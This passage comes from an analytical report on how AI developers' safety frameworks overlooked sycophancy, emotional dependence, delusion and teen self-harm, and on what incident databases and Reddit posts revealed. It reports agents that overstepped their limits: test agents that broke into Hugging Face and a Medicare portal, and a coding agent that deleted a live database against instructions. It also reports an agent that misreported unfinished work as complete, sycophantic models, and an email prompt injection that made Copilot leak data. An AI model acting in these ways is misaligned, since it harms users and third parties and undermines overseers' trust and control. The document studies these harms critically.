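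Even when each bad reply is obvious, scoring replies one at a time doesn't show how many a heavy user receives. Suppose one reply in a thousand is seriously bad. The model then scores 99.9% on a test made of single prompts, and someone who sends 20 messages a week gets about one such reply a year. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so she would have received one or two every week. The rate may be higher for heavy users, because models tend to behave worse late in long conversations.

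### What an average can hide

The third assumption is that averages across users show whether a model is safe. The A/B tests before the April update relied on such averages. Averages are good at detecting slight effects on everybody but very bad at detecting severe effects on a few people.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a developer draws *n* users at random, the chance that none of them is in this state is 0.9993 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% sure of including at least one, the developer needs that chance to fall to 5%:

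*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9993) ≈ 4,300.

A little over 100 outside testers red-teamed GPT-4o, according to its system card. If OpenAI had drawn 100 people at random from its users, the chance of including at least one person in this state would have been about 7%. The real chance was probably lower, since companies choose testers for their expertise and people having a psychotic episode are unlikely to apply.

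Including an affected person also doesn't mean that anyone will notice the effect. Suppose a new version makes things worse only for the 0.07%, who each rate it one point lower on a five-point scale, and everyone else's rating stays the same. The average falls by

0.0007 × 1 = 0.0007 points.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a test would need about 32 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

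Averaging over all users hides the problem, but the same data could reveal it if the developer looked at the affected people separately. In a test with 100,000 users in each group, about 70 people per group would be affected. A one-point gap between those two sets of 70 would be about six times its standard error, so it would be hard to miss.

This calculation generously assumes that people who come to harm are dissatisfied. The users who sent Sam Altman puzzling emails in March 2025 were delighted with ChatGPT, and if they rated it, they probably raised its average. Counting users who show signs of distress would work better than asking for opinions. If a new version doubled the number of such users, a test of this size would show about 140 in the group using it and 70 in the other, even if they all liked the chatbot. To count them, a developer needs software that detects the signs.

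Average results can also hide risks to teenagers. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that most safety benchmarks assume a general population of users, typically adults, although in one national survey 72% of American adolescents had used an AI companion. Kong tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe messages, on school-related requests, such as for help cheating in an exam. Each version missed about half of the unsafe requests. Cheating is much milder than the harms in the lawsuits, and the test had only 65 unsafe prompts, but the result suggests that a filter built around obvious dangers can be poor at recognising dangers particular to children.

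### Who has the power to stop a launch

The fourth assumption is that product teams should handle mental health, while safety frameworks deal with catastrophe. At OpenAI, this division determined who could stop a launch. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews tests in the tracked categories and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In its post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for tracked risks.

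There are good reasons to give this work to product teams. They know how people use a chatbot and can change it quickly, while a specialist in biological weapons has no particular insight into loneliness. But product teams are also responsible for growth, and OpenAI counted frequent return visits as a success. The staff best placed to notice that people were returning too often therefore worked in a part of the company that had reason to welcome those visits.

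### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

Developers can make a largely persuasive case for these choices. They designed frontier safety frameworks for disasters so severe that waiting to learn from the victims would be unacceptable. An engineered pathogen cannot be withdrawn in about a day, as OpenAI's flattering model could be. OpenAI's framework says that lessons from past use are important, but that for entirely new dangers a company may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI wrote that the first version had a similar central thesis, that catastrophic risk requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed.

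A company might take dependence seriously and still rank it below other risks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a man-made pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If dependence on the same model raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year. A developer with only one team to spare should then assign it to preventing a pandemic. Someone who puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 100,000 would calculate an expected toll of 100 deaths a year and reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

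A short list also makes a company more likely to follow its own rules. These policies can require a company to hold back a model or stop developing it, which is very expensive. If dozens of ordinary defects could trigger the same response, staff would be tempted to interpret all the rules loosely. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most instead of expanding it to cover every obligation.

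The dangers on the list have also turned out to be credible. The *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), reports that several leading developers released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against misuse of knowledge about weapons, as a precaution. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test. The company was also preparing another version of its framework. Preventing some flattery would not have justified paying less attention to such dangers.

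Finally, a harm outside the framework can still be covered by another policy or by law, just as a car maker handles seat comfort and brake failure through different procedures. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values that include human agency and care, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Governments and courts can also apply consumer law and product liability.

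The defence explains why emotional reliance is missing from the frameworks, but not why it was also missing from everything else that could stop a release. The division of labour works only if the other policies have tests and somebody has the authority to act on them. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for either sycophancy or emotional reliance. Such tests would have taken little away from work on pandemics, because a set of prompts for detecting flattery needs far fewer resources than an evaluation of biological weapons, and different people would write it.

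The argument that companies can learn about ordinary harms from experience and correct them after release also assumes that they have a way to find the first cases quickly. OpenAI had no search in place for delusions when the first emails about them arrived. Its later governance framework lists user feedback and notification by regulators or the press among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident.

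### Which explanation fits which case

Whether the developer failed to foresee the harm, ranked it low or knowingly accepted it differs between the cases.

OpenAI very likely foresaw the problem of sycophancy, given the published research, the line in the Model Spec and the staff discussions. The lack of a test is consistent with OpenAI having ranked the problem low. The launch decision was closer to accepting a risk, because testers had by then expressed doubts, though the doubts that OpenAI's leaders overrode may have been a vague complaint about tone.

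OpenAI also seems to have known of emotional reliance and ranked it low. It described the harm in 2024 and studied it, but did not use the study in its launch decisions. Part of the reason may be that the harm was hard to define. Many users benefit from a chatbot's companionship, and intervening whenever someone grew fond of one would annoy many people needlessly. That would justify a cautious threshold for intervening, but it would not justify failing to measure reliance at launch.

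Luka, the company behind Replika, is harder to judge. It sold attachment, so its staff almost certainly noticed that customers were attached. They may have seen this as the benefit people paid for and thought it harmed only a few. The Italian regulator's orders don't show what anyone at Luka believed about dependence. Luka's business is consistent with knowingly accepting the harm, but also with sincerely believing that the app did more good than harm.

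Chatbot-related delusion is the best candidate for a harm that developers did not foresee. Neither of the DeepMind documents gave it a category of its own, and the GPT-4o system card did not discuss it. Søren Østergaard predicted it in 2023, but few people read his prediction. OpenAI did know about both sycophancy and emotional reliance, and someone who considered the two together might have wondered how constant agreement would affect a person with a strange idea, though this is easier to see in hindsight. From March 2025, however, the company's leaders had the emails, so ignorance explains little of what they did next, and it has to count as a choice about speed and priorities.

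Suicide fits none of the three very well. OpenAI foresaw the risk and, before release, tested how its models answered questions about suicide, so it can't have ranked the subject at the bottom. The trouble seems to have been the second assumption. GPT-4o scored perfectly on single prompts about self-harm but much lower on longer conversations, and OpenAI reported the lower score only in August 2025, after Adam Raine had died. If OpenAI relied on the single-prompt test, it could sincerely have believed it had dealt with the problem. Raine's parents allege that testing was rushed. No court has ruled on their allegations, but if true, they would suggest something worse than a sincere mistake.

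Megan Garcia alleges that Character.AI's founders left Google partly to escape its safety rules. If true, this would be more direct evidence that developers knew of the risks and accepted them, though the warnings she cites were very general. Meta's written rules are the clearest record of a company foreseeing and permitting conduct that led to harm, though they don't necessarily show that it foresaw the harm.

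The most useful missing evidence about OpenAI is what happened to its research on emotional reliance between August 2024 and April 2025. If nobody proposed a launch test for such reliance, OpenAI probably ranked the harm low out of habit. If someone proposed one and a manager who had seen the figures rejected it, that would be more serious than ranking the harm low.

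## What do outside reports catch that expert risk lists do not?

Expert lists don't always lag behind events. Researchers at DeepMind listed unsafe reliance on chatbots in 2021, years before the first lawsuits. Several research groups have compared such lists with records of harm to see how often the lists lag, but their answers depend heavily on which records they used. Press reports tend to cover sudden events with an obvious victim, while forum posts tend to describe everyday problems that people recognise in their own lives.

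### Model cards, research papers and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms that the press reports. For the developers' risks, they collected about 460,000 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish an AI model. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and limits. They took the risks described by researchers from the MIT Risk Repository and the reported harms from the AI Incident Database.

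Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. The language model GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest, then sorted the mentions and the incidents into the MIT repository's seven categories. Its labels matched a human's for 84% of the risks in a sample of 50.

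| Type of risk or harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

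The first row combines two categories, and the researchers' figure there is what remains after subtracting their other shares from 100%.

Overreliance, the category that includes dependence on chatbots, made up more than three times as large a share of the researchers' list as of the incident record. Anyone who used the database in January 2025 to correct the experts' priorities would therefore have ranked dependence lower, three months before OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot flatter users.

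Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, such as scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The gap is wide for developers but fairly small for researchers, at 17% against 22% for malicious use. The shares also measure different things, because a risk list needs only one entry for fraud however many people lose money, while a database adds an entry for each reported case. A category's share of a list is therefore a weak measure of how seriously its compilers took that risk.

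The developers' column has a more serious limitation. Most people who publish on Hugging Face don't work at frontier laboratories, and the study did not cover internal company records. Many also adapt someone else's model and copy its card. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections, and the comparison counted each copy separately. The 0.6% figure shows that few model cards mention overreliance, but it is very weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google thought of it.

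### Who appears in incident databases

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, manually classified 499 incidents from two databases. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often through deepfakes. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system.

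Generative AI appears to endanger mainly bystanders partly because of what the databases count as an incident. Both define it as a single event, and one adds that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues acknowledge that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking rarely appear in such databases for this reason, and that these harms may fall largely on users.

Some of the 499 incidents may not have harmed anyone, because the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome when reports did not make clear whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers assumed the decision was a mistake.

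They attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use of its product. This seems to be evidence against the idea that outside reports mostly identify problems developers did not anticipate. However, news stories seldom reveal what a developer had anticipated, so the true number could be much higher.

Children are a useful test case because several organisations have published expert guidance on the risks AI poses to them. Kong drew up a list of risks from five such guides, by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety groups, and then searched two incident databases for anything missing. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories already in the guides. This is the clearest result in favour of expert lists, but it doesn't show that the experts identified these harms first, because they had probably read about some of the same cases.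 Kong also notes that reported incidents tend to be extreme, and extreme harms are the easiest for an expert to think of.

### What 575,000 Reddit posts added

Forum users complain about many things that no newspaper would cover. Rowe and colleagues, working at Google, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, to do most of the analysis in five steps.

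1. It picked out posts that described harm from AI or serious distress about it, which left about 575,000.
2. It noted details such as who was affected and how severe the author thought the harm was, then summarised each post in two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short phrases for the problems in each summary, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement".
4. It merged similar phrases, 200 at a time, until about 43,000 were left.
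5. It arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to them.

The researchers had Gemini build this taxonomy without giving it an existing one to copy. Gemini's training data presumably included many, though, so its categories aren't completely independent of the experts'.

To check the first step, two researchers read 50 posts that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. The filter's precision, the share of kept posts that described a harm, was 0.70. Its recall, the share of harm posts that it kept, was 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts described a harm.

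If the precision figure holds generally, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the collection. The recall figure is probably too high, because the sample contained equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, while the filter actually rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed about 104,000 harm posts and kept about 402,000, so that

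recall = 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.79.

Even this estimate depends on a single misclassified post in a sample of 50, so the true error rate among rejected posts could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. At 10%, the filter would have missed more harm posts than it kept. It may be especially likely to miss unfamiliar harms, because the researchers could only describe to it the kinds of harm they had thought of or come across.

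Many of the remaining posts expressed ordinary dissatisfaction. User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, and Rowe and colleagues consider many of these complaints a matter for normal product improvement. Psychological distress made up 14%. About 41,000 posts described anxiety about AI, 19,000 described addiction or dependence, and 5,400 described severe crises, including self-harm and delusions.

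The researchers then compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subcategories of the MIT taxonomy. Theirs fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. It covers cyberattacks but does not mention weapons development. Few people have anything to post about weapons built with AI, so experts have to consider that danger before there are any reports.

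Rowe and colleagues also list harms that were missing from the MIT taxonomy, including the treatment of delivery drivers by pay algorithms, the use of people's data for training without their consent, and the extra work employees face when managers adopt AI too early. Some of these harms are new only in their detail. For example, the researchers match the posts about pay algorithms to MIT's broader category of inequality and declining job quality.

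The detail can still be useful because different privacy problems need different fixes. MIT's taxonomy has one subcategory for breaches of personal privacy, while the Reddit taxonomy distinguishes four privacy problems. A clear policy on keeping data would address a user's fear that a deleted chat still exists, but a user whose privacy settings revert after each update needs the company to stop resetting them.

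The clearest gap in the expert lists was grief over lost AI companions. No taxonomy the researchers reviewed had a directly equivalent category, although Google DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants had described the problem.

The researchers give sycophancy as an example of the phrases Gemini extracted, but none of the 47 subcategories is named after it. Delusions share a subcategory with self-harm. A taxonomy built from users' reports can therefore also hide a harm that users reported, if that harm is merged into a broader category.

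### How quickly the signals appeared

Posts about lost companions rose sharply when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues write that the effects were visible in their data within days, and that their method could cut the time it takes to detect harms from months to days.

The researchers have not yet shown this with a live test. They analysed the posts in 2026, using a taxonomy built from all 18 months, and they knew when OpenAI had changed its product. A team watching in August 2025 would have had to recognise a new kind of complaint before a category for it existed, and to distinguish it from meaningless increases in complaints. The study doesn't estimate how many false alarms that team would have had.

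Faster detection would also have made little difference in that case, since OpenAI heard the complaints immediately and soon restored the old model for paying customers. It could have mattered more for delusions, because users were emailing OpenAI's leaders about their supposed discoveries in March 2025 and the first press investigations didn't appear until May.

The choice of forums also makes trends hard to interpret. The researchers selected the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, then collected posts from those forums back to January 2025. A forum that had many complaints in early 2025 but few a year later would be missing. This may explain part of the apparent growth in complaints.

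### What distorts outside reports

Reporters and editors decide much of what enters an incident database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. Most submitters sent in only one report, while a handful sent in hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received, let alone how serious it was.

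Nearly all the reports were in English. Bowen Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, but she lived in Seattle, where her death could lead to an American newspaper investigation and a lawsuit. If she had lived somewhere with little English-language press, the database would probably have no record of her.

Reddit has different biases. According to Rowe and colleagues, its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so older people, women and people who don't speak English are probably underrepresented. The study also left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, so it may have missed people in serious trouble who didn't write that much about it in public.

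Using several sources does not reliably cancel out these biases, because the sources copy from one another. The teacher who told Rolling Stone about her partner's "spiral starchild" conversations had first posted on Reddit. A case like that can go from a forum to a magazine, then to an incident database and then to a set of test scenarios based on press reports. A reader who finds it in all four may think that four groups discovered the problem independently.

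Careful editors can remove some of this repetition. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. It merged 115 of the records, almost a fifth, because they described events or flaws already on the list.

Lawsuits also distort the record because lawyers are more likely to take cases with a complete chat log, a clear injury and a defendant that can pay. A family whose son died after long conversations with ChatGPT may have such a case, but someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends probably doesn't. Lawsuits can provide unusually detailed evidence about a few cases while making the typical harm look more severe than it is.

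Harms are hardest to count when the victims can't see them. Several job applicants on Reddit received rejections within minutes and suspected that software had made the decision. They would have had much less reason to suspect this if the employer had waited a day to send the email. Another user complained that an AI agent had repeatedly described a system as "fully set up" when it had never built the main part. That user discovered the problem by running a test, but others may have believed the agent. People with delusions can also be unable to see that they are being harmed.

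### Do outsiders also come first where developers are looking?

Outsiders are the first to find many cybersecurity problems, even though developers treat cybersecurity as a severe risk and test for it before release. The registry by Kumar and colleagues contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, sorted by how each problem became known.

| How the problem became known | Records | Records with actual harm |
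|---|---|---|
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |

In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. Disclosures and demonstrations together account for 285 of the records, and only five of those involved actual harm. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. They could do this without hurting a customer, but it would be much harder to demonstrate safely that a chatbot can make someone delusional.

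The low number of harmful cases doesn't prove that early warnings prevented harm, because the registry may list a flaw and a later attack that exploits it as two records. A few sources also strongly affect the results. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the study's main analysis, and none of those 75 involved harm. Without them, the share of records with actual harm rises from 24% to 31%.

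The 92 failures without an attacker reveal a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker trying to manipulate the agent through hidden instructions. None covers a case like the one in July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The chatbot threat models discussed earlier had the same weakness. Other test sets may cover such accidents.

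Ordinary users reported similar accidents. Rowe and colleagues assigned about 8,900 posts to a subcategory for agents that ran out of control, and complaints about agents' privacy and security rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to their computer and found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. People notice when their files disappear, so user reports catch this kind of harm better than they catch dependence or delusion.

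In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and this too came to light outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI therefore recognised the problem later than the victim, Hugging Face, even though OpenAI was running the test and cybersecurity was one of the categories it tracked. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but OpenAI had the records that could connect the attack to its agents, so each company needed the other's information. Similarly, a family with a disturbing chat log needs OpenAI's records to learn whether anyone at the company had noticed.

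OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The disclosure shows that a developer can report an incident itself when it examines what its agents have done. Two incidents are too few to show whether developers or outsiders usually report first, but they suggest that chatbots and agents need to be monitored after release even if the developer tracked the risk beforehand.

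### Getting reports to developers sooner

Developers rarely explain publicly what went wrong after someone reports an incident. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began labeling official responses from companies. Richards and colleagues found this label on 163 reports about 48 incidents (the paper also gives the total as 64 reports at one point), but only five were statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. Even the five volunteered statements included almost nothing about what the company had learned.

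Incidents did not seem more likely to get a response when it was clear who was to blame. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those that got a response. There were so few responses that this difference is only suggestive.

One improvement would be to extend responsible disclosure from security flaws to harmful behaviour. An outsider would report what the chatbot did, which version they used and who might get hurt. The company would have to reply by a deadline and would warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Outside testers would also need assurance that the company wouldn't close their accounts or sue them for testing.

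A reporting system designed for security researchers would have to change to work for psychological harm. The person reporting is often a relative or a doctor, who may not know which model was involved or how to reproduce what happened. A security flaw may take minutes to reproduce, but a delusion can develop over months of private conversation. The report would need to include much of that conversation, ideally with the user's consent, and someone qualified would have to read it.

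A reporting form alone wouldn't be enough, because a company also has to be able to act on a report. OpenAI's leaders received the strange emails of March 2025 before the company had started searching for similar conversations.

Developers and regulators could also search for complaints instead of waiting for people to submit a form. Rowe and colleagues suggest applying their method to support tickets and app-store reviews as well as forums. Their whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, which a university or a small regulator could afford. Reviewers had complained about Replika's sexual content before the Italian regulator acted, so a regular search of reviews might have revealed the problem earlier. Staff would still have to check what the software found, because about three in ten of the posts it kept didn't describe a harm.

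Some companies may admit problems more readily in private. Li and colleagues mention a confidential incident repository that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is developing. NASA runs a comparable voluntary scheme for aviation, which combines several accounts of the same event into one record. Confidentiality would probably encourage more reports, but families and independent researchers could not check whether a company had received earlier warnings.

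Governments can instead require developers to report incidents. This would cover companies that have no commercial reason to volunteer bad news, and it would work for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But a law that requires a report only after a single serious event will miss gradual harms such as dependence, which incident databases also miss. A better trigger for those harms might be a rise in the number of users showing signs of crisis, or a set number of similar complaints within a month.

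The events that lawmakers require developers to report will also shape later statistics. Kumar and colleagues cite a warning from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security breaches, that disclosure laws skew which breaches it contains. If developers have to report break-ins by their agents but not delusions among their users, official records will contain many break-ins and few delusions, however common each is.

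## What did developers and lawmakers change once the harms were known?

OpenAI began withdrawing the update that made its model flatter users within days of the first complaints. It published its first test scores for emotional reliance in October 2025, more than two and a half years after Replika's users had made emotional attachment to chatbots widely visible. The table gives dates for four harms. The three middle columns follow OpenAI, whose changes are the best documented. The brackets show the time since the first public sign of each harm from outside AI companies.

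| Harm | First public sign from outside | OpenAI acknowledges it | OpenAI publishes a test result | OpenAI lets it block a release | First law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Late April 2025, complaints about GPT-4o | 26 April 2025 (two days at most) | August 2025 (over 3 months) | 2 May 2025 (about a week) | 1 January 2027, New York (20 months) |
| Dependence on companions | February 2023, Replika | August 2024 (18 months) | October 2025 (32 months) | No date documented | November 2025, New York (33 months) |
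| Chatbot-related delusion | May 2025, press cases | June 2025 (1 month) | October 2025 (5 months) | No date documented | No date documented |
| Teenage self-harm | October 2024, Megan Garcia's lawsuit | August 2025 (10 months) | October 2025, new set of long conversations (12 months) | No date documented | November 2025, New York (13 months) |

The delays depend heavily on the starting point. Sharma and colleagues published their evidence of sycophancy in October 2023, 19 months before OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's delay in publishing a test for delusions is 26 months, rather than five, if counted from Søren Østergaard's warning in August 2023. Garcia's suit concerned Character.AI, so it is debatable how much of the delay on teenage self-harm was OpenAI's responsibility. The October 2025 date is for a set of difficult long conversations that OpenAI built specially, but its GPT-5 system card had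 already included a self-harm score from longer conversations when it was published in August 2025.

Dependence took the longest to reach a published test, probably because users seldom complained about it and OpenAI had no single update to reverse.

### What OpenAI now tests before a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' impressions, and even if an A/B test looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models before launch and to list known limitations when it announced an update.

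Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April 2025 update. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, so a manager with a deadline could still decide that a vague complaint about tone was not serious enough to stop a launch.

The rule was also of little use for harms that OpenAI couldn't yet measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 three months later, it had no tests ready for emotional reliance or delusions. It built them afterwards and ran them on the version of 15 August and an update of 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break the company's rules.

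| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model would probably have scored somewhat better. The update may have made hallucinations more common, since the rate on a separate test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

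Clinicians who rated the October model for OpenAI found less improvement than automated grading showed. OpenAI reported that they found 42% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance, 39% fewer in those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm. Failures on emotional reliance fell by about 95% between August and October by the automated measure.

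The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, which makes the gap harder to explain. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so one would expect the comparison with GPT-4o to show the bigger improvement. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trains and scores its models with the same written guides, so a model can learn to meet a guide's criteria without satisfying a psychiatrist to the same degree.

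Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Simulations* that most mental health safety tests rely on small, simulated sets of prompts whose relationship to real use is unknown. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has its own mental health chatbot and therefore an interest in how people judge such products, but their criticism is fair. OpenAI's newer tests are less vulnerable to it because they draw on real conversations.

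In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. That moved both to the third of the five stages described at the beginning, measurement before release. It is less clear that they reached the fourth, the power to block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model released in September 2026, uses the word "blocking" for the alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use. OpenAI describes its tests on sensitive subjects as a check that the model "meets our safety bar", which does not specify how badly a model would have to do on emotional reliance before OpenAI delayed it.

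### Changes to conversations and to teenagers' accounts

OpenAI also began switching some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The company's estimates of improvement do not show how much either measure helped.

A later feature, safety summaries, is meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The summaries address a weakness of older tests, which assumed that harm happens in a single reply. OpenAI reported that in internal tests of everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. But OpenAI has limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover emotional reliance, which probably develops more slowly than either.

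OpenAI uses declared and estimated age to judge whether a user is under 18. With these users, Astra should refuse romantic role-play and should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also hides some sensitive content from them and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's tests for under-18s, which include emotional reliance and self-harm. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. These scores again come from OpenAI's own tests on difficult examples, and they don't measure whether teenagers are better off.

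Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the chatbot. Protections that are on by default would reach more children like Sewell Setzer, whose parents, by Garcia's account, did not suspect a chatbot was involved.

Character.AI went further in late October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. A ban is more reliable than better training because it doesn't depend on the model giving good replies, at least for teenagers whose age the company identifies. But some of them had presumably become attached to its characters, and a much smaller change had distressed Replika's users. The ban may also have pushed some teenagers towards apps with fewer safeguards. Researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lost access to learn whether the ban helped.

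### Tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's system cards include a section on user wellbeing. In the February 2026 card, this section contained tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders, according to the table of contents. Anthropic tests sycophancy separately, as part of its alignment assessment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists that assessment apart from the evaluations its own policy requires.

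These tests have detected models getting worse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 responded when users discussed suicide and self-harm. The company addressed most of them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site. This fix is quick, but it might not help users of companion apps built on the same models, because the companies that make those apps write their own system prompts. The following month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and child safety.

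Making a model less sycophantic can also make it less warm. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. A model with a low sycophancy score can still give in to a persistent user, as Sonnet 5 usually did in the long arguments that Tang and colleagues ran.

Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. The company says its wellbeing work includes handling conversations about self-harm and reducing sycophancy. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. But in a stress test based on real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, and Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off with warmth.

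Google DeepMind still tests for harmful manipulation only in cases where someone is misusing the model, so its tests don't cover users who become dependent without anyone intending it.

### Product policy or safety framework?

None of these changes made emotional reliance or delusion a tracked category in a frontier safety framework. The companies dealt with both problems through model training, product rules and ordinary safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives AI companions more prominence than the frameworks do, discussing them under risks to human autonomy. It notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and less social contact.

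Astra's release shows how differently OpenAI treats risks inside and outside its tracked categories. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all its tool use inside the company and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. For emotional reliance, OpenAI improved the training and reported a better score. A model that can attack well-protected computer systems plausibly deserves the stricter treatment, but a new model that made people much more dependent wouldn't automatically trigger comparable measures.

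Outsiders also have more trouble tracking progress on a harm that only product policy covers. OpenAI says that its tests, policies and graders change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. Readers therefore can't use the 97.6% score for emotional reliance from October 2025 to judge whether Astra is better or worse. A developer could fix this without changing its framework by running the same test, unchanged, on every model.

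Because these harms fall under product policy, OpenAI could add a test for delusions within five months of the first press cases, without first showing that delusions met the framework's five criteria. But it can weaken or drop the test just as easily, unless a law requires it.

### From reminders to rules about design

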